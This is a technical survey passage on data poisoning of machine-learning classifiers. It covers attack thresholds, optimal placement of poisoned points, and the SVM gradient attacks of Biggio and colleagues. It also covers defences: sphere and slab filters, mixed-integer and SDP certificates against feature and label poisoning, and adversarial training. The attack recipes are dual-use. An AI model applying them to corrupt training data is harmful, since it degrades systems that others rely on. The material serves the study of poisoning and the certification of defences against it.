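A valid lower bound requires the true value of A(θ) or an overestimate. For an SVM, the difference between two hinge losses is piecewise linear, so a solver can find the maximum on each piece. For logistic regression, the difference is not concave, so a local search may return too small a value and make the bound too high. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* replaces this search with a threshold on the poisoned fraction.

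As before, g_C is the average gradient of the clean loss at θ*. Let g_P be the same average for the poison. Leaving out the penalty, the zero-gradient condition is

g_C + εg_P = 0.

Taking the inner product with θ* reduces this to an equation between two numbers:

⟨θ*, g_C⟩ = −ε⟨θ*, g_P⟩.

Under the hinge loss, a poisoned point with margin t below 1 contributes t to −⟨θ*, g_P⟩, and a point with a margin above 1 contributes nothing. The contribution can therefore never exceed 1. Under the logistic loss it is t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at about 0.278 when t is 1.28. The attacker therefore needs

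ε ≥ ⟨θ*, g_C⟩ for the hinge loss, and

ε ≥ ⟨θ*, g_C⟩/0.278 for the logistic loss.

Computing the threshold takes one pass over the clean data and no training, because the target is known. If the attacker can use any input, meeting the threshold is sufficient as well as necessary. The attacker places the poison on the line through the origin parallel to g_C, where each point's gradient is a multiple of g_C, so cancelling g_C in the direction of θ* cancels it in every direction.

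In the one-dimensional example, g_C is −2 and θ* is −0.025, so the threshold is 0.05, or 10 points out of 200. The earlier lower bound was also 10 points. If the rival is a slightly shrunken copy of the target and inputs are unlimited, the ratio in the lower bound tends to n times the threshold.

An attacker can reach a target with negative ⟨θ*, g_C⟩ at any ε above zero. Scaling up the weights of such a target would lower the clean loss, and a few distant misclassified points are enough to prevent this scaling. Least-squares regression has no threshold for any target, because a single point can produce an arbitrarily large gradient in either direction.

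The threshold can be very low when inputs are unlimited. In the one-dimensional example, the target −0.0025 also misclassifies every clean point, but its threshold is only 0.005. A single point at −400 meets this threshold, though a sphere of radius 42 would exclude it. With a filter, the threshold is still a valid lower limit on ε, but an ε that meets it may no longer be enough to produce the target.

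With more than two classes, the paper proves only a necessary condition. With ten classes, the constant rises from 0.278 to about 1.10, which lowers the threshold by a factor of four. A similar necessary condition, based on the gradient of the last layer, holds for neural networks.

The experiments used the Gradient Canceling attack. On a toy dataset with two features, it cut logistic regression's accuracy from 100% to zero once ε reached the threshold. On all ten MNIST digits, the target was a logistic regression model 71 percentage points less accurate than the clean one, and its threshold was ε = 1.15, which means more poison than clean data. The attack lowered accuracy by 70 points at that threshold, by 64 points at ε = 0.1 and by 23 points at ε = 0.03. A high threshold therefore does not show that a dataset is safe, because an attacker can cause most of the accuracy loss without reaching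 the target. The figure of 1.15 comes from the two-class formula, which the paper used because it predicted the results better, although no theorem supports it for ten classes.

### Two Gaussian classes

A dataset is safe only if every harmful target model is hard to reach. In 2023, Suya and colleagues looked for properties of the data that create this difficulty. They define an optimal attack as a set of at most εn feasible points that gives the highest possible test error after training. Their theory replaces the clean and poisoned sets with probability distributions. Several leading attacks on the Enron dataset got weaker as the poisoned fraction grew, which the theory rules out for an optimal attack.

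The optimal attack has an exact formula in one simple case. Two equally common classes have a single feature, which is normally distributed in each class with standard deviation σ, and the class means are D apart. The learner minimises the hinge loss, but its weight can only be +1 or −1, so training determines only a direction and a cut-off. Poisoned inputs must lie between −u and u. If u is large enough compared with the class means, an optimal attack puts all the poison at the two ends, with positive labels at −u and negative labels at u.

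The result depends on whether the poison can flip the sign of the weight. If it can, the test error becomes Φ(D/2σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and this is one minus the clean error. If it can't, the poison only shifts the cut-off by some distance s, and the error is

½Φ((2s − D)/2σ) + ½Φ((−2s − D)/2σ).

Suppose the means are at −5 and 5, σ is 5 and ε is 0.03. The clean error is 15.9%. Without a flip, the attacker can move the cut-off by about 0.5, which raises the error to only 16.0%. A flip would raise it to 84%, but the poison would have to lie about 188 units from zero. Flipping becomes easier as u grows. It is harder when the classes are well separated, because the flipped model then has a much higher clean loss.

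The sudden jump comes from fixing the size of the weight. When Suya and colleagues let the size vary in simulations, the error rose gradually with u. Distant poison adds more loss when the weight is large, as in the penalty εr‖θ‖ for the sphere filter. The learner therefore shrinks its weight, which reduces the clean points' margins, so a small shift of the boundary causes more mistakes.

### Separation, spread and the size of the feasible set

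For general data, Suya and colleagues measure everything along the direction of the clean model's weights w. The score of an input x is ⟨w, x⟩, and three quantities describe the scores:

- Sep is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- SD is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, pooled over both classes.
- Size is the highest score of any feasible point minus the lowest.

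They prove that, for the hinge loss, the test error after an optimal attack is at most

(clean loss of the clean model) + ε(1 + Size).

This is the upper bound U(θ) evaluated at the clean model, using a simple overestimate of the worst poisoned point's loss. The proof assumes that the clean model's boundary passes through the feasible set, a condition stated only in an appendix. High separation and low spread keep the first term small, and a small feasible set limits the second.

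The bound is loose. Even after minimising U(θ) over all models, Suya and colleagues obtained bounds of 20.1% for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish at ε = 0.03 without a filter, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. The bounds rank the two datasets correctly but do not show that either is safe.

The three quantities are more useful as ratios, which do not change when w is rescaled. Suya and colleagues compared them with the largest rise in an SVM's test error under any of four leading attacks at ε = 0.03:

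| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error (percentage points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
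| IMDB | 11.9% | 19.1 | 2.57 | 0.002 |

The attack was too slow to run on IMDB, so the rise in error for that dataset is taken from Koh and colleagues, whose attacks had to pass filters that were not used for the other datasets. "Enron, filtered" is Enron without the 3% of e-mails closest to the clean boundary. Its clean error is almost zero, but it is as vulnerable as the original, so high clean accuracy does not indicate robustness.

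Both ratios separate the three robust datasets from the rest, but the table has only eight rows, including three pairs of MNIST digits and two versions of Enron. Adult also fits partly because Suya and colleagues computed the ratios using only test points that the clean model classifies correctly, reasoning that an attack can add mistakes only on those points. On all test points, Adult's Sep/SD falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's, although poisoning raises its error by only 3.2 points.

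The figure for Dogfish is uncertain too. The attackers could see the test images and raised the error on them to 31.8%, but the error on the clean training images rose only to 6.5%. Suya and colleagues attribute much of the test error to overfitting and took both sets into account.

Changing one dataset gives stronger evidence than comparing different ones. On MNIST-1-7, Suya and colleagues widened the permitted range of poisoned pixels from [0, 1] to [0, 10]. Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.02, and the error added by poisoning grew from 2.4 to 15.6 points, increasing at every step in between. Nothing else changed, so the larger feasible set must have caused the difference. In a second experiment, they replaced easy images with copies of images near the boundary. Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55 and the added error grew to 8.1 points, but Sep/Size also fell by about half, so the effect of separation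 remains unclear.

Better features can improve both ratios. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from image networks at different stages of training. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage. Each ratio's correlation with the damage was −0.98. When the networks were trained without images of trucks or ships, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size.

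The ratios are not a good guide to vulnerability across different kinds of model. A small network on MNIST had lower ratios than a much deeper one on CIFAR-10, yet its error rose by 9.6 points, compared with 13.7 for the deeper network. The Gaussian theory also does not describe real data closely. If Enron's classes were normally distributed, equally common and equally spread, a Sep/SD of 1.18 would imply a clean error of about 28%, almost ten times the actual error.

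### Why IMDB is easy to poison

Steinhardt and colleagues conjectured that the irrelevant words in IMDB enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes further apart. The geometry of the sphere filter supports this. If d irrelevant features each have variance v, they add about dv to a typical clean point's squared distance from its centroid. The defender must then set a larger radius to keep the same share of the clean data, and the attacker can use that whole radius to change words that do affect the classifier.

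Irrelevant words can also matter without a filter. Suppose each word's count can take any value between its lowest and highest count in the data, as Suya and colleagues assume for Enron. Size is then the sum over all words of |wᵢ| times the width of that range. A word with zero weight adds nothing, but if all the ranges are equally wide, 10,000 words with a weight of 0.01 add as much as 100 words with a weight of 1.

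IMDB's Sep/Size of 0.002 is the lowest in the table, about a hundredth of the value for MNIST-1-7, as the conjecture predicts. But the size of the feasible set only partly explains why text is vulnerable. When Suya and colleagues protected Enron with the sphere and slab filters, its Sep/Size rose from 0.01 to 0.11, close to the 0.14 of the MNIST digits 4 and 9. The attack still raised the error by 25.6 points, compared with 6.6 for those digits. Enron's scores remained widely spread relative to the distance between the classes (Sep/SD of 1.18).

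The number of features does not determine vulnerability either. IMDB has about 17 times as many word features as Enron, but in Koh and colleagues' experiments with filters, the strongest attack raised the error by about 17 points on IMDB and 21 on Enron. IMDB's higher Sep/SD may explain why it did no worse. One could test the conjecture directly by deleting the irrelevant words from IMDB, resetting the filter's thresholds and repeating the attack.

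## Kernel classifiers and mixed-integer certificates

The calculations for linear classifiers let the attacker choose the feature vector of a poisoned point directly. With a kernel, the attacker chooses only the input x, which determines its vector φ(x) in the richer feature space. The kernel value k(x, x′) is the inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, and a kernel SVM gives an input x the score

Σ yᵢαᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b,

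where the sum runs over the training points, b is an intercept, and each weight αᵢ lies between 0 and a cap κ. Less regularisation means a higher cap.

Any calculation that uses only inner products also works with a kernel, but the attacker can no longer place poison at arbitrary points in feature space. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, x) = 1, so every input maps to a vector of length 1. If two inputs have a kernel value of 0.1, the mean of their feature vectors has squared length (1 + 1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.55, so no input maps to it. The two-point theorem requires such means to be feasible, so it does not apply here, and a strong attack on a kernel classifier may need many distinct inputs.

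A kernel with k(x, x) = 1 also limits the damage that each poisoned point can do. Write θ = Σ yᵢαᵢφ(xᵢ) for the model in feature space and leave out the intercept. No vector of length 1 can have a score larger than ‖θ‖ in either direction, so no input can have a hinge loss above 1 + ‖θ‖. It follows that

M ≤ (clean loss of θ) + ε(1 + ‖θ‖)

even if the defender uses no filter. An unfiltered linear classifier has no such limit. The bound may still be loose, since a kernel model often needs a large ‖θ‖ to fit the clean data. At ε = 0.03 and ‖θ‖ = 10, the last term is 0.33.

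### Gradients through the SVM dual

The weights αᵢ solve the SVM's dual problem, an equivalent form of the training problem with one variable per training point. At the optimum, a point with αᵢ = 0 has a margin of at least 1, a point with αᵢ = κ has a margin of at most 1, and a point with a weight in between has a margin of exactly 1.

Biggio and colleagues use these conditions to compute how the SVM responds when the attacker moves a poisoned point x_c. As long as no point changes its role, only the intercept and the weights of the points exactly on the margin can change. Let S be the set of those points, and let Qᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). The margins in S must stay at 1 and the sum Σ yᵢαᵢ must stay at 0, which gives

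Q_SS dα + y_S db = −α_c dQ_Sc,

y_Sᵀ dα = 0.

This linear system has one equation for each point in S and one for the sum. Solving it and applying the chain rule gives the change in validation loss. Because the points in S must stay on the margin, the equations account for the resistance from clean points that Koh and colleagues' formula misses when the hinge loss is not smoothed.

The position of x_c enters only through the derivatives of the kernel:

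| Kernel | k(xᵢ, x_c) | Derivative with respect to x_c |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | ⟨xᵢ, x_c⟩ | xᵢ |
| Polynomial | (⟨xᵢ, x_c⟩ + R)^p | p(⟨xᵢ, x_c⟩ + R)^(p−1) xᵢ |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x_c‖²/2) | γk(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c) |

The attacker moves x_c itself, so the result is always a real input. Earlier attacks on non-linear models could only construct points in feature space, and Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker has no practical way to supply data there.

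The search can stall in two ways. If the SVM fits the poisoned point with a margin above 1, α_c is zero and so is the gradient. The attacker should therefore start deep inside the other class. With the RBF kernel, the gradient is also close to zero when x_c is far from the training data.

The evidence for non-linear kernels is limited. Biggio and colleagues tested the RBF kernel on two overlapping Gaussian classes in the plane, with 25 training points each. They retrained the SVM with the poisoned point at each grid position and found that the gradient search had reached a good local maximum. Their MNIST experiments used only the linear kernel.

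### The seven-vector SDP in feature space

The SDP for moving filters finds the worst poison from the Gram matrix of seven vectors: four poisoned points, the two clean centroids and θ. It carries over to a kernel if the sphere and slab filters measure distances in feature space. The kernel version below is derived but untested, since Steinhardt and colleagues' experiments used linear classifiers.

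The defender can compute the six known entries of the matrix from kernel values. If the positive class has n₊ clean points, its centroid μ₊ is the average of their feature vectors, so

⟨μ₊, μ₊⟩ = (1/n₊²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of positive points. The other entries are similar: ⟨μ₊, μ₋⟩ is the average kernel value between the two classes, ⟨θ, μ₊⟩ is the average score of the positive points without the intercept, and ⟨θ, θ⟩ is Σ yᵢyⱼαᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). The 22 unknown entries and the linear constraints stay the same. An intercept only adds a known constant to each margin. The SDP needs at least seven dimensions to be exact for given shares, and the RBF kernel's feature space has infinitely many.

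If k(x, x) = 1, the SDP gains a constraint. Each of its four poisoned vectors stands for a weighted mean of real poisoned points, and a mean of vectors of length 1 has length at most 1. The defender can therefore require

⟨a, a⟩ ≤ 1

for each poisoned vector a, which is linear in the Gram matrix. Requiring equality would be a mistake, because it would exclude the means and could push the computed value below the true maximum.

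The sphere constraint can also be tightened. For a real input x and an estimated centroid μ̂,

‖φ(x) − μ̂‖² = 1 − 2⟨φ(x), μ̂⟩ + ‖μ̂‖²,

so the input passes a sphere filter of radius r exactly when

2⟨φ(x), μ̂⟩ ≥ 1 + ‖μ̂‖² − r².

The inner product ⟨φ(x), μ̂⟩ is the average kernel value between x and the training points of its class. For the RBF kernel, this measures how densely the class fills the region around x, so the filter deletes inputs from sparse regions. The condition is linear in φ(x), so a weighted mean of passing points also satisfies it. For vectors shorter than 1, it is stricter than the original sphere constraint, so using it can only tighten the bound. RBF kernel values are never negative, so the defender can also require every inner product between two poisoned vectors, or between a poisoned vector and a clean centroid, to be nonnegative.

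For given shares, the result is an upper bound, because every real attack satisfies these constraints after merging. The random search over the shares weakens the bound as it did for linear classifiers. However, the attack found by the SDP may be impossible, since the SDP can choose vectors that are not the image of any input or the mean of any set of images. An attacker would then have to look for real inputs whose images average close to those vectors, for instance by gradient search, and might not find any. Without a real attack, the defender has no lower bound on M and cannot measure the duality gap.

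### Certifying one prediction with kernel intervals

The minimax bound limits the average loss, but it does not show whether an attacker can change a particular prediction. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam et al., 2024) certifies individual predictions of kernel SVMs. The attacker can shift the features of certain training inputs by at most a distance δ, but cannot add points or change labels. The certificate replaces the bilevel problem with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

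The method starts from the dual of an SVM without an intercept. For m training points with kernel values kᵢⱼ, the learner minimises

½ Σ yᵢyⱼαᵢαⱼkᵢⱼ − Σ αᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ κ.

This problem is convex, and setting every αᵢ to κ/2 satisfies all its constraints with room to spare. Under these conditions, the optimality conditions describe exactly the solutions that training could produce, so they can replace training in the attacker's problem. They are

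Σⱼ yᵢyⱼαⱼkᵢⱼ = 1 + uᵢ − vᵢ,

uᵢαᵢ = 0 and vᵢ(κ − αᵢ) = 0,

with uᵢ and vᵢ at least 0. The left-hand side of the first equation is the margin of point i. It can exceed 1 only if αᵢ = 0 and can be below 1 only if αᵢ = κ.

Next, the defender computes an interval [Lᵢⱼ, Uᵢⱼ] for every kernel value that the attacker can change. For the linear kernel, shifting xᵢ by at most δ changes ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ by at most δ‖xⱼ‖. If the attacker can shift both inputs, the change is at most δ‖xᵢ‖ + δ‖xⱼ‖ + δ². For the RBF kernel, the distance between the inputs changes by at most δ if one input shifts and 2δ if both do, and the kernel values at the smallest and largest possible distances are the ends of the interval.

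The conditions still contain products of unknowns. The MILP replaces each product αⱼkᵢⱼ with a new variable zᵢⱼ and uses binary variables sᵢ and tᵢ to handle the products that must be zero. Let ŷ be the clean model's prediction for the test input t. The program is then

minimise ŷ Σ yᵢzₜᵢ

subject to

αⱼLᵢⱼ ≤ zᵢⱼ ≤ αⱼUᵢⱼ,

Σⱼ yᵢyⱼzᵢⱼ = 1 + uᵢ − vᵢ,

0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ Msᵢ and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ κ(1 − sᵢ),

0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ M′tᵢ and αᵢ ≥ κtᵢ.

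Here M and M′ are large constants, unrelated to the minimax loss. If sᵢ is 1, αᵢ must be 0 and uᵢ can be positive. If sᵢ is 0, uᵢ must be 0. The variable tᵢ does the same for vᵢ. Constants that are too small would exclude possible attacks, and checking that they are large enough is in general at least as hard as solving the bilevel problem. Here the intervals and the cap κ limit every margin, so Gosch and colleagues can derive constants that are large enough. If the minimum is above 0, no allowed attack can change the prediction.

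The optimality conditions and binary variables are exact. The relaxation comes from treating the kernel values as independent, although they all depend on the same few inputs, so the MILP can combine values that no set of inputs could produce. It doesn't even require kᵢⱼ and kⱼᵢ to be equal, since zᵢⱼ and zⱼᵢ have separate constraints.

In a small example, two training points have opposite labels, the kernel is RBF and the cap κ is 2. The attacker can shift only the positive point. Its kernel value with the test input is at least 0.32, and its kernel value q with the negative point is between 0 and 0.1. The negative point's kernel value with the test input is fixed at 0.3. In a real SVM both weights are 1/(1 − q), so the score is at least 0.32 − 0.3 = 0.02 and the prediction stays positive. The MILP can use q = 0 in the positive point's margin and q = 0.1 in the negative point's, which gives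 weights of 1 and 1.1. The score is then 0.32 − 0.33 = −0.01, so the MILP cannot certify the prediction even though it is robust.

The seven-vector SDP avoids this kind of inconsistency because its matrix must be positive semidefinite. However, it covers only the average loss against a given model, whereas the MILP includes retraining.

### From kernel machines to wide neural networks

Gosch and colleagues apply the certificate to neural networks through the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For two inputs, the NTK is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters, averaged over random initial parameters. An infinitely wide network, trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer, converges to the SVM with its NTK as the kernel, so a certificate for this SVM also holds for the network.

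For a network whose narrowest layer has width w, the difference in output is of order (ln w)/√w with high probability. The constants in this bound are unknown, according to a later paper by the same group, so a defender cannot calculate how wide a network must be for the certificate to hold.

The experiments used graphs such as citation networks, where each node is a paper and its features come from the text of its abstract. The task is to classify all the papers from a few labelled ones. This suits the MILP, which has two binary variables for each labelled paper. The two-class version of the citation network Cora-ML has 1,235 papers. With 20 of them labelled, the MILP has 541 variables, 40 of them binary, and certifying one prediction took from a few seconds to a minute on one processor. On the seven-class version with 140 labelled papers, certifying one prediction took from one minute to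 ten hours on two processors.

The method certified some predictions even when the attacker could alter every labelled paper, which is impossible for certificates that allow arbitrary changes to the attacker's points. Networks that use the citation links had much higher certified accuracy than a network that ignores them. Gosch and colleagues also ran a gradient attack through the SVM's training to see how many predictions an attacker could actually change. The certificate was close to the attack's result for small δ but looser for large δ, as expected from the independent intervals.

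The defender has to name the inputs that might be poisoned, and the MILP allows all of them to change at once. If the attacker could alter any 5% of the data but the defender does not know which 5%, the defender must treat every unverified input as alterable, which makes the certificate pessimistic.

### An exact certificate for changed labels

If the attacker changes labels and leaves the features alone, the kernel values stay fixed. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, use this to remove the relaxation. The unknown products now contain labels, which are +1 or −1, and linear constraints can represent the product of a two-valued variable and a bounded one exactly. For a new label ỹᵢ, the variable zᵢ = αᵢỹᵢ satisfies

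−αᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ αᵢ,

αᵢ − κ(1 − ỹᵢ) ≤ zᵢ ≤ κ(1 + ỹᵢ) − αᵢ.

These inequalities force zᵢ = αᵢ when ỹᵢ = 1 and zᵢ = −αᵢ when ỹᵢ = −1. The margins also contain products of two labels and a weight, which a second set of inequalities handles in the same way. Another constraint limits the number of changed labels. The MILP has three binary variables for each labelled point, and its answer is exact for the SVM.

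A real attacker poisons the training set once, but certifying each prediction separately lets the attacker choose a different set of labels for every test point. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also compute a collective certificate, which finds the largest number of predictions that a single set of label changes can alter. Computing it adds one binary variable for each test point.

The difference is large. On two-class Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers, the separate certificates could not certify any prediction of the graph networks against four changed labels. The collective certificate showed that more than 40% of predictions would survive for several of these networks. The table gives the average percentage of 50 test predictions that no single attack can change, over five random splits:

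| Labels changed (out of 20) | Graph convolutional network | Linear graph network | Network that ignores links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 63.2 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 43.6 | 46.0 | 38.8 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 45.2 | 37.6 |
| 6 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 34.4 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 17.2 |

These figures count predictions that stay the same, whether right or wrong. They hardly fall as the number of changed labels rises from three to six, and Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain why. One untested explanation is that the best attacks push nearly every test point into one class, which leaves the predictions already in that class unchanged.

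The separate certificates each took a few seconds to several minutes. The collective ones took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days. Trying every set of label changes is feasible for 20 labels, although Sabanayagam and colleagues dismiss it as infeasible beyond one or two changes. There are only 60,460 ways to change at most six of the 20 labels. The kernel values stay the same, so if training an SVM on 20 points took a millisecond, the whole search would take about a minute.

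The MILP has a clearer advantage with more labels. In these experiments, the citation network Citeseer has six classes and 120 labelled papers. Each changed label can become any of the five other classes, so there are about 57 trillion ways to change exactly six labels. The MILP took between 1 and 30 minutes to certify a prediction exactly. One changed label cut the graph convolutional network's certified accuracy from 66% to 10.7%, and two cut it to zero. The linear graph network's certified accuracy fell from 65.3% to 35.3% with one changed label and to 9.3% with two. A faster, relaxed version, which lets the attacker choose labels separately for each of the six one-against-the-rest classifiers, gave almost the same results for the linear network, 34.7% and 8.7%.

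### Label changes when the learner is unknown

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, define the robustness of a test point as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the new labels and gives the test point the class the attacker wants. The definition does not assume a particular loss. They prove that deciding whether this robustness is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

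The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of nodes in a graph that touches every edge. Each node becomes a training point with its own feature equal to 1 and a negative label. Each edge becomes a positive point with a 1 in the features of its two end nodes and in one extra feature. The test point has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as negative. The weight on the extra feature must then be negative, so at least one end node of every edge must have a positive weight. The attacker has to change that node's label, so the attack that changes the fewest labels gives a smallest vertex cover.

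This argument works for classifiers without an intercept, but the paper allows one. With every weight at 9 and an intercept of −10, the nodes and the test point score −1 and the edges score 17, so the attacker needs no label changes for any graph. The result still holds if the training set also contains more positive copies of the zero vector than the graph has nodes. Changing all their labels would take more changes than a vertex cover, so at least one copy keeps its positive label. That rules out a negative intercept and restores the argument.

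The minimum number of label changes is hard to compute exactly, so Gupta and colleagues bound it from both sides. For the upper bound, they add more copies of the test point than there are training points, all with the wanted label, and train a classifier. If it gives the test point this label, changing the original labels it gets wrong is sufficient. For the lower bound, they split the data into parts, use a MILP to find the fewest mistakes possible on each part, and add up the results. This sum is a lower bound because a single classifier for the whole dataset must make at least the minimum number of mistakes on each part.

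On 15 datasets with between 1,335 and 80,136 training points, the upper bound took less than two minutes per test point and the lower bound less than four. The two are far apart:

| Dataset | Training points | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 |
| SST film reviews, word features | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 |
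| Census Income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

The average lower bound was below 1 on 11 of the 15 datasets, so it usually certifies very little.

A high robustness value would not guarantee that an SVM is safe either. The definition requires a classifier that fits every label after the attack, so labels that were already hard to fit count towards the total. A real learner tolerates mistakes and may change its prediction after far fewer label changes. On the SST reviews, an older method that uses the learner's loss proposed an average of 67 label changes, compared with the upper bound of 1,758. Retraining with those changes produced the target prediction 61% of the time.

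### Training a kernel SVM against changed labels

A defender can also train the classifier to withstand label changes. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) does this with an SVM. Each round of training starts by ranking the points by their dual weights, since points with high weights influence the boundary most. The method then flips the labels of k points chosen at random from the top 2k, takes one gradient step on the SVM's dual with the new labels, and moves the weights to the nearest values that satisfy the dual's constraints.

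If the data already contain wrong labels, some of the flips correct them. This is plausible because the SVM often fails to fit a mislabelled point and gives it a high weight. Bal and colleagues report that the method corrected 25–35% of the poisoned labels.

The table compares the final test accuracy with that of an ordinary SVM that uses the same RBF kernel. Moon is a synthetic dataset with two features. For IMDB, the inputs are outputs of RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers had also trained on the reviews.

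| Dataset and share of labels changed | Ordinary SVM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, none | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Moon, 10% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Moon, 20% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| Moon, 25% | 71.7% | 76.8% |
| IMDB, 10% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| IMDB, 40% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

The method helped a lot on Moon at high levels of poisoning but hardly at all on IMDB. RoBERTa's own classifier fell to 77.2% on IMDB with 40% of the labels changed, so most of the improvement over it came from using an SVM. Bal and colleagues prove that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, but this is not a certificate because it does not limit the damage that an untested attack could do.

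### Encoding the steps of training

The optimality conditions can replace training only if the learner reaches the minimum of a convex problem. Training a neural network of ordinary width doesn't guarantee this, and a learner may also stop early. Sosnin and colleagues therefore encode the gradient steps instead. Their attacker can alter up to a fixed number of training points, either by moving each one a small distance or by replacing it with any point from a bounded region.

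A binary variable for each training point indicates whether the attacker has altered it. For each training step, the program contains the model's score on each example in the batch, the hinge loss, the gradient and the updated weights. The weights and the inputs are both unknown, so the scores contain products of two unknowns, which make the problem a mixed-integer quadratic program. This is harder to solve than a MILP. Other binary variables indicate whether each example has a positive hinge loss at each step and, in a neural network, whether each hidden unit is active. The objective can be the number of test mistakes after the last step, so this certificate can measure indiscriminate damage without using the training loss as a substitute.

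Abstract Gradient Training (2025), an earlier framework from the same research group, instead computes a range for each parameter after every training step. The ranges contain every model that an allowed attack could produce, so the guarantees are valid. This method takes much less computation and can handle larger models, but the ranges may become too wide to certify anything.

A one-parameter example shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is ½(θ − x)², the step size is 0.1, and the attacker can choose x from a range of width 0.1. Each step moves θ a tenth of the way towards x, so after 50 steps the possible values of θ span less than 0.1. The simplest interval arithmetic computes one range for θ and another for the gradient θ − x, then subtracts them as though they were unrelated. The computed width grows from w to 1.1w + 0.01 at each step and reaches about 11.6 after 50. The mixed-integer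 program uses the same θ in both places and finds the true range.

Exactness is expensive. For a linear model trained on 100 points with 50 full passes, the quadratic program needs 5,000 binary variables for the hinge losses alone. The methods based on optimality conditions need a few hundred, however long training lasts:

| Method | Binary variables for a linear model with m training points | Tightness |
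|---|---|---|
| Gosch and colleagues | 2m | relaxed, because kernel values vary independently |
| Sabanayagam and colleagues | 3m | exact for the SVM |
| Sosnin and colleagues | about one per example per step, plus 2m | exact for one training run |
| Abstract Gradient Training | none | relaxed at every step |

The exact method can also use the ranges from Abstract Gradient Training, which takes less computation. The quadratic program needs limits on every score and weight to set its large constants, and these ranges can supply them. Tighter limits usually make a mixed-integer program easier to solve.

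The exact certificate applies to a single random seed. It assumes fixed initial weights and a fixed order of training examples, with each poisoned point in the same position as the one it replaces. A different order could produce a different model, which the certificate would not cover. The SVM certificates do not have this limitation, because the SVM's solution does not depend on initialization or data order.

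## What the bounds say about defences

For a given filter, dataset and attack size, the minimax calculation produces an upper bound on the loss and a concrete attack. If the bound is low, the filter works, because no attack of that size can do much harm. If the attack does serious damage, the filter fails, whatever the bound. If the bound is high and the attack is weak, the result is inconclusive, because either the bound is loose or a better attack exists.

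A finding that a defence passes depends on the approximations that link M to the test loss, but a finding that it fails does not. Even with a small duality gap, a high bound doesn't show whether the defence fails, because the loss may come from poisoned points that the learner never fits, as in the one-dimensional example with r = 20.

### Which filters pass

The oracle filter works on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish even at ε = 0.3, where the bounds on test error are 7% and 10%. The filter with estimated centroids probably works on both datasets at ε up to 0.05, although the random search behind that result could have missed a worse attack. At ε = 0.3 it fails, with test errors of 40% and 22%. The two filters differ only in where the centroids come from, so a defender who expects a lot of poison should first protect the centroids.

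The oracle filter does not protect IMDB: with it in place, 3% poison still raised the test error from 12% to 23%. The gap between the bound and the attack is wide, but the attack alone shows that the filter is inadequate. Better estimates of the centroids would at best reproduce the oracle filter, so defending IMDB requires a different kind of filter or a different learner.

### Stronger regularisation

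In Koh and colleagues' Enron experiment with different penalties λ, stronger regularisation generally made poisoning more damaging under the sphere filter, even though regularisation limits how much any single point can change the model. The filter deletes the same points whatever the value of λ, so the extra errors must come from the effect of λ on the trained model.

Regularisation can stop a model from fitting the clean data and the poison together. Suppose half the clean points are at (2, 0) with label +1 and half at (−2, 0) with label −1. The attacker puts all the poison at (−30, 20) with label +1, and ε is 0.1. The model θ = (0.5, 0.8), whose length is about 0.94, has zero loss on every point, using its second weight to fit the poison. If the learner caps the length at 0.5, it can still fit the clean data alone with θ = (0.5, 0). But with the poison present, the best model under that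 cap is about (0.25, 0.43), and the average clean loss rises from 0 to 0.49.

Weak regularisation is not a reliable defence either. At λ = 0.009 with the sphere filter, test error stayed below 10% under the gradient attack but reached 22% under the minimax attack with target parameters. Both attacks were designed for a λ ten times higher. Koh and colleagues advise attackers to plan for a low λ in case the defender chooses one. Very weak regularisation also allows the kind of overfitting that makes Dogfish vulnerable.

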